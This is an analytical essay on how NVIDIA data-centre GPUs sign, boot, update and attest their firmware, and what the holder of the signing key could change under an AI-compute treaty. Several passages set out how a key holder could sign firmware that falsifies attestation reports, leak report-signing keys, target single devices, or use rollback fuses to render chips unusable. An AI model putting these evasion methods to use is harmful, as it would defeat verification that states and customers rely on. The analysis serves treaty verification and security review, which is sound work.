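# Who controls the firmware of AI chips: signing keys, updates and treaty verification

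## How accelerator firmware is signed, started and measured

AI accelerators are the chips that train and run large AI models. Each contains a few small security processors that start the chip, check the firmware it starts with, and can send an outsider a signed report of the firmware and settings in use. These processors run only code signed by the company that made the chip. If two rival states agreed to limit AI computing and used these reports to check each other, one of them would probably be home to that company.

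How much power this gives the company, and the government whose laws bind it, depends on how the chips start and how they produce their reports. NVIDIA publishes overviews of both for its data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI accelerator), but it omits many details, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) supplies much of what was missing. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, combined patents, talks and forum answers with experiments in which they intercepted the traffic between NVIDIA's drivers and an H100, a GPU of NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Developers of an open-source Linux driver for the same GPUs have separately documented the start-up sequence from the driver's side.

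### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Firmware is the software that a device's internal processors run, underneath the operating system and the user's programs. In a GPU, it sets up memory, allocates the chip's resources and enforces the security settings. Anyone who can replace the firmware can change much of what the chip does, so the chip checks it before running it.

That check uses two cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-384, the function NVIDIA uses here, produces a 48-byte fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

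A public-key signature shows who approved a file. The signer has a private key *sk*, which stays secret, and a matching public key *pk*, which anyone may have. For a file *m* and a hash function *H*, the signer computes

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*)),

and anyone who has the file, the signature and the public key can test whether Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m*), *s*) comes out true. Without *sk*, producing a valid *s* is not feasible. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of *sk* approved exactly this file. It is no evidence at all of what the file does when it runs.

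A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, such as a company or a single chip. The key that verifies the signature may need its own certificate, and so on up the chain to a root certificate. The root's holder signs its own certificate, so anyone who relies on the chain must already trust the root.

### From power-on to a running GPU

When a Hopper GPU gets power, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) runs first, without waiting for the server's main processor. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP's first instructions sit in a boot ROM, read-only memory inside the GPU that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. Nothing checks this code, and engineers call it the root of trust because every later check relies on it being sound.

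The FSP's boot ROM checks the FSP's firmware before running it. Some boards also have an external root of trust, a Microchip controller beside the GPU. The startup order comes from a 2024 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 … the same thing?*, in an answer that Gu and colleagues attribute to an NVIDIA engineer. The external controller, if present, starts first and checks the FSP's firmware before the boot ROM does. The GSP (GPU System Processor), which manages the GPU while it is running, starts after the FSP, followed by SEC2, a security processor that decrypts and verifies data for protected workloads.

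The chip needs the server's help to start the GSP. By the time the operating system loads NVIDIA's driver, the program through which the server controls the GPU, the FSP has already started and is waiting for a message. Gu and colleagues traced what happens next. The driver takes two firmware images, GSP-FMC and GSP-RM, from its installation files and puts them in unprotected system memory. It then sends the FSP the memory address of GSP-FMC, along with a SHA-384 hash, a public key and a signature. On Hopper, the key and signature use RSA-3K, a standard signature scheme with 3,072-bit keys. The FSP copies the image, verifies the signature and lets the image run. If the FSP checks the copy, the server cannot swap the image between the check and the start.

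GSP-FMC repeats the procedure for GSP-RM, the program that then controls the GPU. It reserves memory on the GPU, copies GSP-RM into it, verifies that image and points the GSP at its first instruction. The Linux kernel documentation expands FMC as "Falcon Microcontroller", while Gu and colleagues expand it as "First Mutable Code". The second describes the image's role better because GSP-FMC is the first code on the GSP that NVIDIA can change after the chip has left the factory.

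SEC2's startup is harder to follow because it happens entirely inside the GPU. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an earlier version of their work, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) could not establish how SEC2's firmware reaches the chip or how NVIDIA updates it. They guessed that the GSP checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware with a public key embedded in the hardware.

| Code on a Hopper GPU | Where it comes from | What checks it | Basis |
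|---|---|---|---|
| FSP boot ROM | Fixed in the silicon | Nothing | Linux kernel documentation |
| FSP firmware | Flash memory on the board | External controller, if present, then the FSP's boot ROM | NVIDIA forum answer |
| GSP-FMC | NVIDIA's driver package | FSP | Linux kernel documentation and Gu and colleagues |
| GSP-RM | NVIDIA's driver package | GSP-FMC | Linux kernel documentation and Gu and colleagues |
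| SEC2 firmware | Unknown | Probably the GSP | Guess by Gu and colleagues |

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a company white paper, gives the outcome of this sequence as official NVIDIA policy: the GPU executes only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and hardware prevents changes to the firmware from loading until the next reset. The earlier V100 could already authenticate its firmware. With the T4, NVIDIA also began encrypting firmware to make it harder for attackers to search for flaws, and the Ampere generation added the external controller. Such encryption would also make it harder for treaty inspectors to examine the firmware.

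### The public key that arrives with the firmware

The server sends the FSP both the firmware and the public key, which come from the same file, even though the check is supposed to guard against the server. If this were the only check, an attacker could make Verify return true by generating a new key pair, signing a malicious image with the new private key, and sending the image, the new public key and the signature together.

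So the FSP must have another way to recognise NVIDIA's key. The usual method is to burn a hash of the approved public key into the chip's fuses, which the factory can set once and nobody can reset. The chip hashes whatever key it receives and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. NVIDIA documents this method for Jetson Thor, a computing module that other companies build into their products. According to NVIDIA's *Fuse Configuration File*, Thor supports up to 16 public keys, and a fuse called PublicKeyHash holds a single hash computed from the hashes of all 16. The company that builds Thor into its product generates these keys, so NVIDIA already sells hardware that recognises keys other than its own.

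The Linux kernel documentation and the two papers by Gu and colleagues contain no comparable statement about the data-centre GPUs. A fused hash is the most likely arrangement, but this is an inference from common practice and from a sister product. The H100 has a Level 2 certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, and its security policy may show whether the chip uses a fused hash. *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a notice from Corsec, the consultancy that worked on the validation, directs readers to that policy on the website of the US standards institute NIST. This matters for a treaty because the arrangement determines whether anyone could add a second key, or substitute a different one, in chips that customers already own.

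NVIDIA also appears to use more than one signing key. The kernel page gives RSA-3K for both Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, but the key and signature lengths in the actual files don't fit that for every Blackwell chip. Timur Tabi (2026), an NVIDIA engineer, posted the lengths on the Linux kernel mailing list in June. For the Hopper chip gh100, the key and signature are each 384 bytes, or 3,072 bits, which fits RSA-3K. The Blackwell chip gb10b has the same lengths, but gb100 and gb202, also Blackwell chips, have a 96-byte signature and a 97-byte key. Tabi did not name the scheme behind the shorter lengths, and the 97 bytes puzzled him. Both lengths match signatures on a 384-bit elliptic curve, where a signature is two 48-byte numbers and a public key is two 48-byte coordinates plus one byte for the format. If that reading is right, NVIDIA signs with at least two private keys, and any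 custody arrangement would have to cover them all.

### Ampere and Blackwell

Some of the evidence on broken signature checks concerns chips older than Hopper, so the Ampere boot sequence is also relevant. On an Ampere GPU, a boot ROM in SEC2 checks a program called Booter, which then runs on SEC2 and checks GSP-RM before GSP-RM starts on the GSP. Booter runs in what NVIDIA calls heavy-secure mode, with access to nearly everything on the chip, and the hardware verifies its signature. GSP-RM runs in the more restricted light-secure mode, and Booter verifies it instead of the hardware, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* explains. A fault in heavy-secure code would therefore undermine the checks on everything that code loads.

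Ampere has another heavy-secure program, FWSEC, which is stored with the rest of the GPU's start-up code in a memory chip on the board. After a reset, it checks and loads firmware for several of the GPU's other small processors, and it too has RSA-3K signatures, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. The driver later calls FWSEC again to reserve a protected region of memory. Zhi Wang, who wrote the kernel page on the FSP, said this step comes just before Booter in an exchange with Courbot (2026), the developer who accepted the page. The driver therefore has to extract several programs and start them in the right order on Ampere, while a single message to the FSP replaces these steps on Hopper.

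Blackwell's startup is mostly the same as Hopper's. Hubbard (2026) notes in a driver patch that the kernel developers use the same FSP procedure for both, with version 1 of the message for Hopper and version 2 for Blackwell. But Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's own driver that, beginning with Blackwell, can start the GSP through SEC2 instead, and they infer that NVIDIA is gathering the early security functions in SEC2. A user's fault report on NVIDIA's forum, *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, quotes a "SEC2 secure boot timeout" error from a small desktop machine with a Blackwell-generation chip. This also suggests startup through SEC2, though one message from one broken machine is weak evidence. Some Blackwell chips may well start through the FSP and others through SEC2.

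### How updates arrive

Two pieces of GPU firmware, GSP-FMC and GSP-RM, come with the driver. Gu and colleagues describe the first as an archive inside the driver's source code and the second as a file that the installer puts in a system directory. The driver supplies both to the GPU each time it starts it, so updating them requires only a new driver version and a restart.

The other route is through flash memory on the board, which keeps its contents without power. It holds the VBIOS, the code and data that the GPU needs before any driver is present. According to the NVIDIA forum answer on the root of trust, on boards with an external root-of-trust controller, that controller authenticates updates to the flash and reads and checks its contents at start-up.

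Both routes run through the owner of the machine, who decides whether and when to install a new version. The chip accepts only versions that NVIDIA has signed, and a rollback counter in the chip can also stop the owner from going back to old ones. If NVIDIA cannot reach a data centre remotely, it cannot install new firmware there without the owner's cooperation. A state that distrusts an update can therefore refuse it, but it would also miss any security repairs in the same package.

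Some changes to a GPU's behavior need no new firmware. The FSP gives access to parameters that NVIDIA calls knobs, including the confidential computing mode, the memory's error correction and the configuration of NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Each knob has an active value, which applies until the next start, and a persistent value, which the board stores for later starts. Two GPUs with identical firmware can therefore behave differently, so an inspector needs to know the settings as well as the firmware version.

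### How a GPU reports on itself

Secure boot ensures that NVIDIA signed the firmware, but it does not show anyone outside the machine which of the many signed versions is running, and some of those versions have known flaws. Attestation is meant to provide that information. NVIDIA designed it for cloud customers who rent a GPU from an operator they do not fully trust. The customer's work runs in a confidential virtual machine, a part of the server that the main processor shields from the operator. A program there, called the verifier, examines the GPU before any sensitive data goes to it. A treaty inspector would be in much the same position as the customer, with a foreign state in place of the cloud operator.

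Attestation starts with a Device Identity Key, unique to each GPU, which the factory burns into the fuses. According to NVIDIA's patents, only SEC2 can read it. The GPU derives a second key pair, the attestation key, to sign its reports, and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

Gu and colleagues have published two differing accounts of how the GPU derives that second key pair. In the 2025 paper, the pair comes from measurements (hashes that the chip records) of security fuses that NVIDIA sets during manufacture. In the 2026 paper, the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of specific firmware. Under the later account, a change in the measured firmware gives the GPU a different attestation key, so a new version cannot sign as an old one, whereas under the earlier account the key would stay the same whatever firmware was running. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*,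 which lists what a verifier checks, supports the later account. One check is that the "FWID" in the certificate matches the report, and in DICE, the industry standard for keys of this kind, "FWID" refers to a hash of the firmware.

A full check then goes as follows.

1. The verifier picks a random number, the nonce, and asks the GPU for a report that includes it. A recording of an old report will have the wrong nonce.
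2. It collects a chain of five certificates. The attestation certificate and the device identity certificate come from the GPU. The provisioner, model and root certificates come from the driver. Since the driver might be compromised, the verifier throws away the root certificate it has received and uses its own copy.
3. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
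4. It checks the report's signature with the public key in the attestation certificate.
5. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and downloads the matching reference values, the lists of hashes that NVIDIA considers correct. NVIDIA publishes these as signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests, one for the driver's firmware and one for the VBIOS.
6. It compares the hashes in the report with the reference values. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

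The report consists of 64 records and a block of data that identifies the versions. Each record has a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. NVIDIA's list also has entries for whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debugging facilities are enabled.

The term "driver measurement" can be misread as a check of the driver program itself. In a forum thread titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes modifying NVIDIA's kernel driver, loading the altered version and being surprised that attestation still passed. The reply explains that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver program. That program runs on the server's main processor, which needs its own attestation. The GPU report also covers only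 firmware and settings, not what the chip is computing, so a forbidden training run and a permitted weather simulation could produce identical reports.

Outsiders are not sure which processor produces the report. According to NVIDIA's patents, it is SEC2; according to a 2023 talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference, it is the FSP; and according to the forum answer on the root of trust, part of the GSP's firmware signs the report. Gu and colleagues consider the choice between the FSP and SEC2 irrelevant to security, since the user has to trust both anyway. That is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts NVIDIA, but an inspector who does not would want to examine the code that writes the report, and would currently have to examine the firmware of all three processors.

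Besides signing firmware, NVIDIA certifies each chip's identity, answers revocation queries and issues the reference values. A check through another company can still depend on NVIDIA. Intel's attestation service, for example, can cover an NVIDIA GPU along with an Intel processor, but it uses NVIDIA's verification service and reference values for the GPU. According to NVIDIA's March 2026 documentation, every certificate chain for the external root-of-trust controllers leads to an NVIDIA root, and NVIDIA does not support attestation certificates from anyone else.

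Each device's private identity key is supposed to stay inside the device. NVIDIA states in its documentation for network switches that only the attesting device holds this key. If the same is true of GPUs, NVIDIA cannot simply forge a particular chip's report at its headquarters. It would have to get altered firmware onto that chip or certify a false identity. But the factory burns the identity key into a GPU from outside the chip, and a foreign government has no obvious way to confirm that nobody kept a copy.

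An inspector could reduce the dependence somewhat by archiving the reference values and making the comparison on its own computers. It would then notice if a GPU moved to firmware that was not on the archived list. The hashes on the list identify firmware files but don't reveal their contents, so the inspector would still need the firmware in readable form to judge what it does.

### AMD, Google and Huawei

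An agreement on AI computing would also have to cover other makers' accelerators, whose arrangements may differ from NVIDIA's. AMD's Instinct GPUs have a security processor called the Platform Security Processor. The Linux driver loads firmware through it, so the driver package is one route for updates, as it is for NVIDIA. AMD also has the same home government as NVIDIA. Google designs its TPUs (tensor processing units) and runs most of them in its own data centres. For those TPUs, Google decides both what firmware to sign and what to install, so the division between vendor and owner gives no protection.

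Huawei, which makes the Ascend chips, is based in China, so the United States would instead have to ask whether a rival government could change what the chips report. For each of these product lines, an inspector would have to find out which public keys the chip accepts, how the hardware recognises them, and who issues the reference values. NVIDIA's documents only partly answer these questions for the H100.

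## What the holder of the signing key can change

NVIDIA uses separate keys to sign firmware, reference values, the chips' own certificates and the revocation service's responses. Gu and colleagues found that the certificate chain for the reference values is distinct from the chain that identifies the GPUs. A treaty could give these keys to different parties, but NVIDIA currently holds them all. It also decides when to publish updates, a decision that requires no key.

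### Signing new firmware

Whoever holds the firmware key can make the chip run any program the hardware permits. On a Hopper GPU, such programs can affect most of what a cloud customer or an inspector cares about. Gu and colleagues found evidence that SEC2 sets up the protected region of the GPU's memory and switches the chip into confidential computing mode, in which the server's operator can't read the customer's data. The GSP and the driver agree on a secret and use it to derive the 44 session keys that protect traffic between the server's processor and the GPU. New GSP firmware could do this correctly and also pass the secret to someone else. New SEC2 firmware could leave part of the memory unprotected. Both possibilities are inferences from what the two processors control, and Gu and colleagues report no such firmware.

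The key holder can't rewrite the boot ROM or reset a blown fuse. Some protections are built into circuits that firmware can't override, but NVIDIA has not fully documented which ones. Firmware signed by the key holder has no effect until the machine's owner installs it.

### Firmware for one customer or one device

NVIDIA already signs different firmware for different models. In the release notes for its confidential computing software, NVIDIA (2025) sets a minimum firmware version of 96.00.D9 for the H100 and H200, 96.00.D0 for the H20 and 96.00.5E for the H800. NVIDIA designed the H20 and H800 for China under American export rules. Anyone checking a Chinese data centre would therefore expect its chips to have their own firmware, so a version made specially for them would not look odd.

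The vendor could target a smaller group by signing a separate image and sending it to one customer. Its hash would differ from everyone else's, so customers who compared their reports might notice. A list of target devices inside the common image would be harder to spot. A program that can read each GPU's unique identity could behave differently only on the listed chips, and the hash would be the same on all of them. NVIDIA has not disclosed which firmware can read the identity, but it has the information needed to draw up such a list. According to the privacy notice in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service, the company collects users' IP addresses and their GPUs' unique identities to run the service and for security and troubleshooting.

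### How rollback protection works

A signature on firmware stays valid after someone finds a flaw in that firmware. An attacker could therefore install the flawed release again, and the signature check would pass. Rollback protection closes this gap with a version number in the firmware and a counter in the chip. The firmware *m* has a version *v*(*m*), the counter stands at *c*, and the chip runs *m* only if the signature is valid and

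*v*(*m*) ≥ *c*.

NVIDIA describes its version of this mechanism in detail for its automotive chips, in NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*. On those chips it works as follows.

1. The version number goes into the signed part of the firmware's header. Changing the number would invalidate the signature.
2. The program that loads the firmware compares the number with the counter before running anything. If the number is lower, the chip stops and goes into recovery or tries a second stored copy of its start-up software. If the number is equal or higher, the firmware runs.
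3. NVIDIA's own firmware then repeats the check on itself.
4. If the firmware is newer than the counter requires, the bootloader can raise the counter by burning fuses. It first checks that the device maker has opted in and that the voltages and temperature are suitable. If the physical conditions are wrong, it carries on starting the chip and tries again next time.
5. The bootloader raises the counter only to the lower of the versions in the two stored copies, so that the spare copy still works.
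6. On chips with their security mode switched on, the bootloader blocks further fuse burning before it hands over to the operating system.

For NVIDIA's firmware, the counter is the sum of two values. NVIDIA burns one into the chip on the production line, and no software can change it afterwards. The other can rise in the field. For the early boot program MB1, the factory value has 7 bits, so it ranges from 0 to 127. The field value has 32 fuses, and burning each one adds one, so it can rise at most 32 times over the chip's life. The total can't fall because nobody can restore a burned fuse.

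Two of these safeguards protect the device maker from outsiders but not from NVIDIA. The opt-in check is in software, as NVIDIA notes, so a signed bootloader without it could raise the counter on a chip even if the device maker had never opted in. The block on fuse burning is meant to stop malicious software from raising the counter so high that no existing firmware will start. But the bootloader applies the block only as it finishes, so whoever signs the bootloader could have it burn fuses before then.

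The checks are also uneven. Firmware for the Falcon processors, a family of small controllers that NVIDIA uses in many of its chips, only checks itself. The documentation lists the loader's check for this firmware as to be determined. An old program that checks itself does so with old code, and if the flaw is in that code, a later release can't repair the copy an attacker already has.

### An example with five releases

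Suppose a chip's counter stands at 7, with 5 set at the factory and 2 in the field. The vendor has signed releases with version numbers 5 to 9. Release 8 has a security flaw, which release 9 repairs. The vendor then wants to raise the counter to 9, which takes two more fuses.

| Firmware | Who can supply it | Counter at 7 | Counter at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases 5 and 6 | Anyone with the files | Refused | Refused |
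| Release 7 | Anyone with the files | Runs | Refused |
| Release 8, with the flaw | Anyone with the files | Runs | Refused |
| Release 9, repaired | Anyone with the files | Runs | Runs |
| Release 8's code, signed again as version 10 | Vendor only | Runs | Runs |

While the counter is at 7, the owner can choose between releases 7, 8 and 9. An owner who wants to exploit the flaw can install release 8 even after release 9 comes out. The attestation report would normally reveal this, since release 8 has its own hash, but the flaw might allow the owner to falsify the report.

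Once the counter reaches 9, the owner can use only release 9. If release 9 turns out to have a serious fault, the owner can't return to release 7 and has to wait for the vendor to sign release 10.

The counter doesn't restrict the vendor in the same way, because the vendor chooses the version numbers. It can sign any code as release 10, including the flawed code of release 8. It could also sign a bootloader that raised the counter to 12 before any release 12 existed. After its next restart, the chip would have no firmware it was allowed to run, and it would be unusable until the vendor signed a release numbered 12 or higher. A state that bought its chips from a rival's company might worry more about this than about false reports.

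The owner's only defence is to refuse release 9. On the automotive chips, the counter rises only when the chip is running newer firmware, so refusing would leave it at 7. If the owner installed release 9 in one stored copy and left release 8 in the other, the counter would rise only to 8, and the flawed release would still run. To rule out release 8, an inspector would have to check both copies or the counter.

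### What NVIDIA leaves out for data-centre GPUs

NVIDIA has published some of the effects of rollback protection on the H100 and its successors, but very little about how it works. The clearest statement is in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which says that customers who use the confidential computing features with HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later can't go back to 1.7.1 or earlier, because NVIDIA does not support it. (HGX boards carry several GPUs, usually eight, in one server.) The August 2025 release notes make 1.8.0 the minimum for confidential mode on the H100 and H200, so an owner who wants to use that release has to give up the older firmware.

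"Not supported" could mean that a counter in the chip rejects the old version, that the update program refuses to install it, or only that NVIDIA won't help if something goes wrong. A counter seems most likely, because NVIDIA's article on the H100 lists "firmware revocation" among the security features that the company added with the Turing and Ampere generations. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) also includes software rollback attacks among the threats that confidential mode is meant to handle. Neither source describes the mechanism.

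NVIDIA discloses much more about products that other companies build into their own products. The *Security* chapter for its Jetson modules covers rollback protection and the revocation of signing keys separately, and its automotive documentation gives the name and size of each fuse field. NVIDIA appears to have published no equivalent for its data-centre GPUs. Outsiders don't know which pieces of firmware have a rollback counter, what makes it increase, whether the owner has to agree, or how many increases a chip has left.

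They also don't know whether the attestation report includes the counter. According to the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU measures its fuses, but the answer doesn't specify which ones. An inspector who visits or queries a site only occasionally needs proof that the counter stands at 9 to rule out the owner going back to release 8 tomorrow. A report that the chip is running release 9 today isn't enough.

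### Issuing and withdrawing reference values

NVIDIA generates reference values when it builds each driver and VBIOS, and describes its online service as the "single, authoritative source" for them. The company that changes the firmware therefore also declares the new hash correct. Besides firmware, NVIDIA's manifests have values for the hardware configuration, the state of the chip after start-up and some of its settings while running.

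A repair feature on some Hopper GPUs illustrates this power. When a channel of the GPU's memory fails, NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently disable it by burning fuses, which avoids replacing the whole GPU. The burned fuses change the measurements, so repaired GPUs could fail attestation with several driver versions between 550.54.14 and 550.113. NVIDIA told customers in an advisory that such failures were not a security vulnerability and recommended version 550.127.05 or later, which accepts repaired chips.

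There is no reason to doubt this explanation. Still, a changed hash looks the same whether it comes from a repair or from tampering, and customers had to rely on NVIDIA to tell them which it was. The case is mildly encouraging for an inspector, because a small physical change to the chip showed up in the report.

NVIDIA can also withdraw a version. If a verifier can't find reference values for a driver or VBIOS, the check fails, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to stop using versions for which the failure persists. An inspector could guard against withdrawal by keeping copies of the manifests. NVIDIA's verification program can read manifests from local files, according to its instructions. The list of available manifests is public, and a wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, gives the command for retrieving it.

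In 2025 NVIDIA announced that its reference-value, revocation and attestation services, previously open to everyone, would require an access key tied to an NVIDIA account from August 15. The company could presumably refuse someone an account, or give different accounts different answers. For sites without an internet connection, it offers Trust Outpost, which stores reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises. Customers can get Trust Outpost only by agreement with the company, according to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

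### Revoking certificates and withholding updates

A certificate authority can cancel a certificate it has issued, for instance after a key leaks. NVIDIA's revocation service has covered the H100's device certificates and the certificates for its reference values since July 2023, according to NVIDIA's *Releases* page for the service. NVIDIA can therefore withdraw trust from a single GPU or a whole firmware version.

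It can also put a certificate on hold, which in the underlying standard is a revocation that the issuer can later undo. The compatibility matrix lists this as a possible status for a firmware version. NVIDIA's tools warn the user when they find a certificate on hold, and the user can set the verification program to continue anyway if the certificate belongs to a reference-value file.

Revocation changes what a verifier concludes but doesn't change anything inside the chip. In full confidential mode, the driver doesn't accept work until somebody sets a "ready" flag on the GPU. The attestation software normally does this after a successful check, but NVIDIA notes that users can set the flag by hand. A state could therefore keep using its chips after NVIDIA had revoked all their certificates, but it could no longer prove, with NVIDIA's backing, what they were running. The vendor or its home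 government could abuse revocation to make chips with accurate reports fail an inspection, but could not use it to make chips with false reports pass.

The vendor can get a similar result by doing nothing, because certificates expire. When the certificate behind a version's reference values expires, NVIDIA's guide tells users to move to a newer version with a valid one. When a device's own certificate expires, the guide tells them to replace the device. The Python edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* gives the same advice for a GPU whose certificate chain contains a revoked certificate. If a country were cut off from updates, its chips would gradually stop passing NVIDIA's standard check, and it would have no fixes for newly discovered flaws. In the example above, withholding release 9 would leave the owner to choose between release 8, with its known flaw, and release 7.

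An agreement could require inspectors to accept archived reference values after their certificates expire. It could not make up for missing security repairs, because the chip would reject any repair not signed by the key holder.

### Changing settings without new firmware

Some of the FSP's stored settings, called knobs, take effect very early. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the Linux driver queries the FSP before it loads any firmware, to determine whether the GPU should run in vGPU mode. This mode lets several virtual machines share the GPU.

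The vendor decides which knobs exist, and the owner can set at least some of them. A server operator can switch confidential mode on or off with NVIDIA's tools and then reset the GPU. The kernel documentation gives the command for reading the other knobs but doesn't specify who may change them or whether a change needs NVIDIA's signature. A signed update could presumably add a knob or change who may use it.

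Whether an inspector would notice a changed setting depends on whether the chip measures it. There is good evidence that it does for confidential mode. According to NVIDIA's 2025 release notes, a GPU fails attestation if it is started in the developer variant of this mode, which lets programmers use performance counters that the normal mode disables. There is no comparable public statement for each of the other settings.

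### Could an update change the chip and leave its report unchanged?

The power to make a chip misreport its firmware would damage a treaty more than any of the key holder's other powers. An accurate report would reveal new firmware, but the vendor might be able to sign firmware that behaves differently and still produces the old report.

Whether an inspector can detect a change depends on which code changes. A program can't be trusted to measure itself, so each stage of start-up measures the next one before running it. If only the later program changes, the earlier one records a new hash. The vendor can add this hash to its reference values so that the check passes, but an inspector with an archived list will see that the hash is new. If the measuring program changes, it can record the old hash for whatever it loads next.

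The table applies this to the H100. It combines published descriptions with reasoning, because NVIDIA has not explained which processor takes which measurement.

| What changes | Effect on the report | Could the report look the same? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSP-RM | New hash | No, if the code that measures it is unchanged | NVIDIA documents the measurement; the condition is reasoning |
| GSP-FMC | New hash and probably a new report-signing key | No, if unchangeable code derives and certifies the key | Gu and colleagues; the condition is reasoning |
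| FSP or SEC2 firmware | Unknown | Possibly, if this firmware takes measurements or can use the identity key | Reasoning |
| A setting | New value, if the chip measures that setting | Yes, for any setting it doesn't measure | Documented for the developer mode only |
| Boot ROM or circuits | None that an outsider could rely on | Yes, but only in newly made chips | Reasoning |

The entry for GSP-FMC assumes that Gu and colleagues (2026) are right that the report-signing key depends on the firmware. NVIDIA has not published how the key is calculated, but the general method is well known, and Google's *Open Profile for DICE* describes a version of it in detail.

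The chip starts with a secret *U*, which only unchangeable code can read. That code hashes the first updatable program and combines the result with *U*:

*K*₁ = KDF(*U*, *H*(program 1, configuration, authority, mode)).

KDF is a key derivation function, which turns a secret and some other data into a new secret. Nobody can work backwards from *K*₁ to *U*. "Authority" stands for the public keys that the chip accepts for firmware, and "mode" for whether the chip is in, say, normal or debug operation. The chip derives a key pair from *K*₁ and issues a certificate for it, signed with a key derived from *U*. It then locks *U* away and starts program 1, which repeats the procedure for program 2 with *K*₁ in place of *U*:

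*K*₂ = KDF(*K*₁, *H*(program 2, configuration, authority, mode)).

Suppose the approved version of program 1 has the hash *a*, and the vendor signs an altered version whose hash is *b*. The boot ROM computes *K*₁ from *b* and issues a certificate that includes *b*. The altered program can write *a* in its report, but it can't sign with the key that belongs to *a*, because computing that key requires *U*. NVIDIA's verifier checks that the firmware hash in the certificate matches the one in the report, so it would catch the mismatch. To get the altered program through an ordinary check, the vendor would have to list *b* as correct, where an inspector could see the entry.

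The altered program could still falsify the measurements of everything that starts after it. It has *K*₁, from which it can compute a valid *K*₂ for any hash, including that of an approved program 2 that isn't running. However, its own hash remains in the certificate chain. If every updatable program is part of such a chain, the hash of the earliest altered one always appears there, and an inspector who finds an unfamiliar hash should disregard all measurements that come after it.

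So if the H100 follows this method throughout, a signed update can't change the measuring code and leave the evidence unchanged. The published information isn't enough to establish that the H100 follows it throughout. Gu and colleagues link the device's identity certificate to the GSP's boot ROM and describe the GSP-FMC being loaded and checked before the GPU derives the report-signing key. This fits the method well, but they don't specify which measurements go into the key. Those measurements may not include the FSP's firmware, which runs earlier and can also change.

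Google's profile strictly forbids updatable software from having access to the hardware secret. According to NVIDIA's patents, only SEC2 can read the GPU's identity key, which signs the certificate for the report-signing key. This could be sound if only SEC2's boot ROM can use the identity key. But if SEC2's updatable firmware can use it too, an altered version could make up a new report-signing key and certify it with the hash *a*. The patents cover many possible designs and may not describe the H100 exactly, so they don't establish which is the case.

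NVIDIA could settle part of this by publishing more, as it has for BlueField-3, a processor that handles network traffic in data centres. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that one certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and another contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. If NVIDIA published similar details for the GPUs, including the FSP and SEC2, inspectors would know where the chain begins and which programs it includes.

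### What key derivation cannot prevent

Even a complete chain only identifies programs. If the approved release already contains a hidden function, the vendor doesn't need an update to change how the chip behaves. The function could wait for a certain date or command, and the hash would be the same before and after it activated. Inspectors could find the function only by examining the code, which is harder where NVIDIA has encrypted the firmware.

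A hidden function or an ordinary security flaw could also leak the report-signing key. Suppose release A sends its key out of the chip while running. The owner then installs release B, which copies A's measurements into its reports and signs them with A's key. The key's certificate is genuine and still names A. The verifier's nonce doesn't help, because B can sign each new one. Revoking the certificate would stop this, but someone would first have to discover the leak, and on NVIDIA's GPUs, NVIDIA controls revocation.

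The method also depends on *U* staying inside the chip. The derivation always gives the same result for the same inputs, so anyone with a copy of *U* can compute the key for any firmware without having the chip. Google's profile allows several ways of installing *U*. In one, the manufacturer generates *U* outside the chip, writes it in and is supposed to destroy its copy. In another, the chip combines a random value from the factory with one it generates itself, and neither value is enough on its own.

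The second arrangement would suit a treaty better, because the factory would never need to hold the full secret. NVIDIA's GPUs seem closer to the first, since the factory burns in the identity key. Even under the second arrangement, the vendor could still use its certificate authority to certify a key pair from a laboratory computer as if it belonged to a real GPU. An inspector could make this harder by recording each chip's public identity key when the agreement began and rejecting any other key later, though that would not expose keys that were already false when recorded.

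## The case for leaving the key with the vendor

The simplest proposal is to leave the signing key with the vendor. The vendor knows the chip's undocumented circuits, can test new firmware on them, and can release a fix without asking anyone's permission. If something goes wrong, customers know whom to blame. A vendor caught abusing the key would also lose sales.

The nearest thing to a public defence of this arrangement is NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement against proposals for switches that could disable GPUs remotely. Export Compliance Daily (2025) covered it that August. NVIDIA argues that any built-in control for outsiders gives attackers a target, and that such controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Its main example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in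 1993. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with the system. NVIDIA contrasts this with its own updates, which it says it provides "with the user's knowledge and consent".

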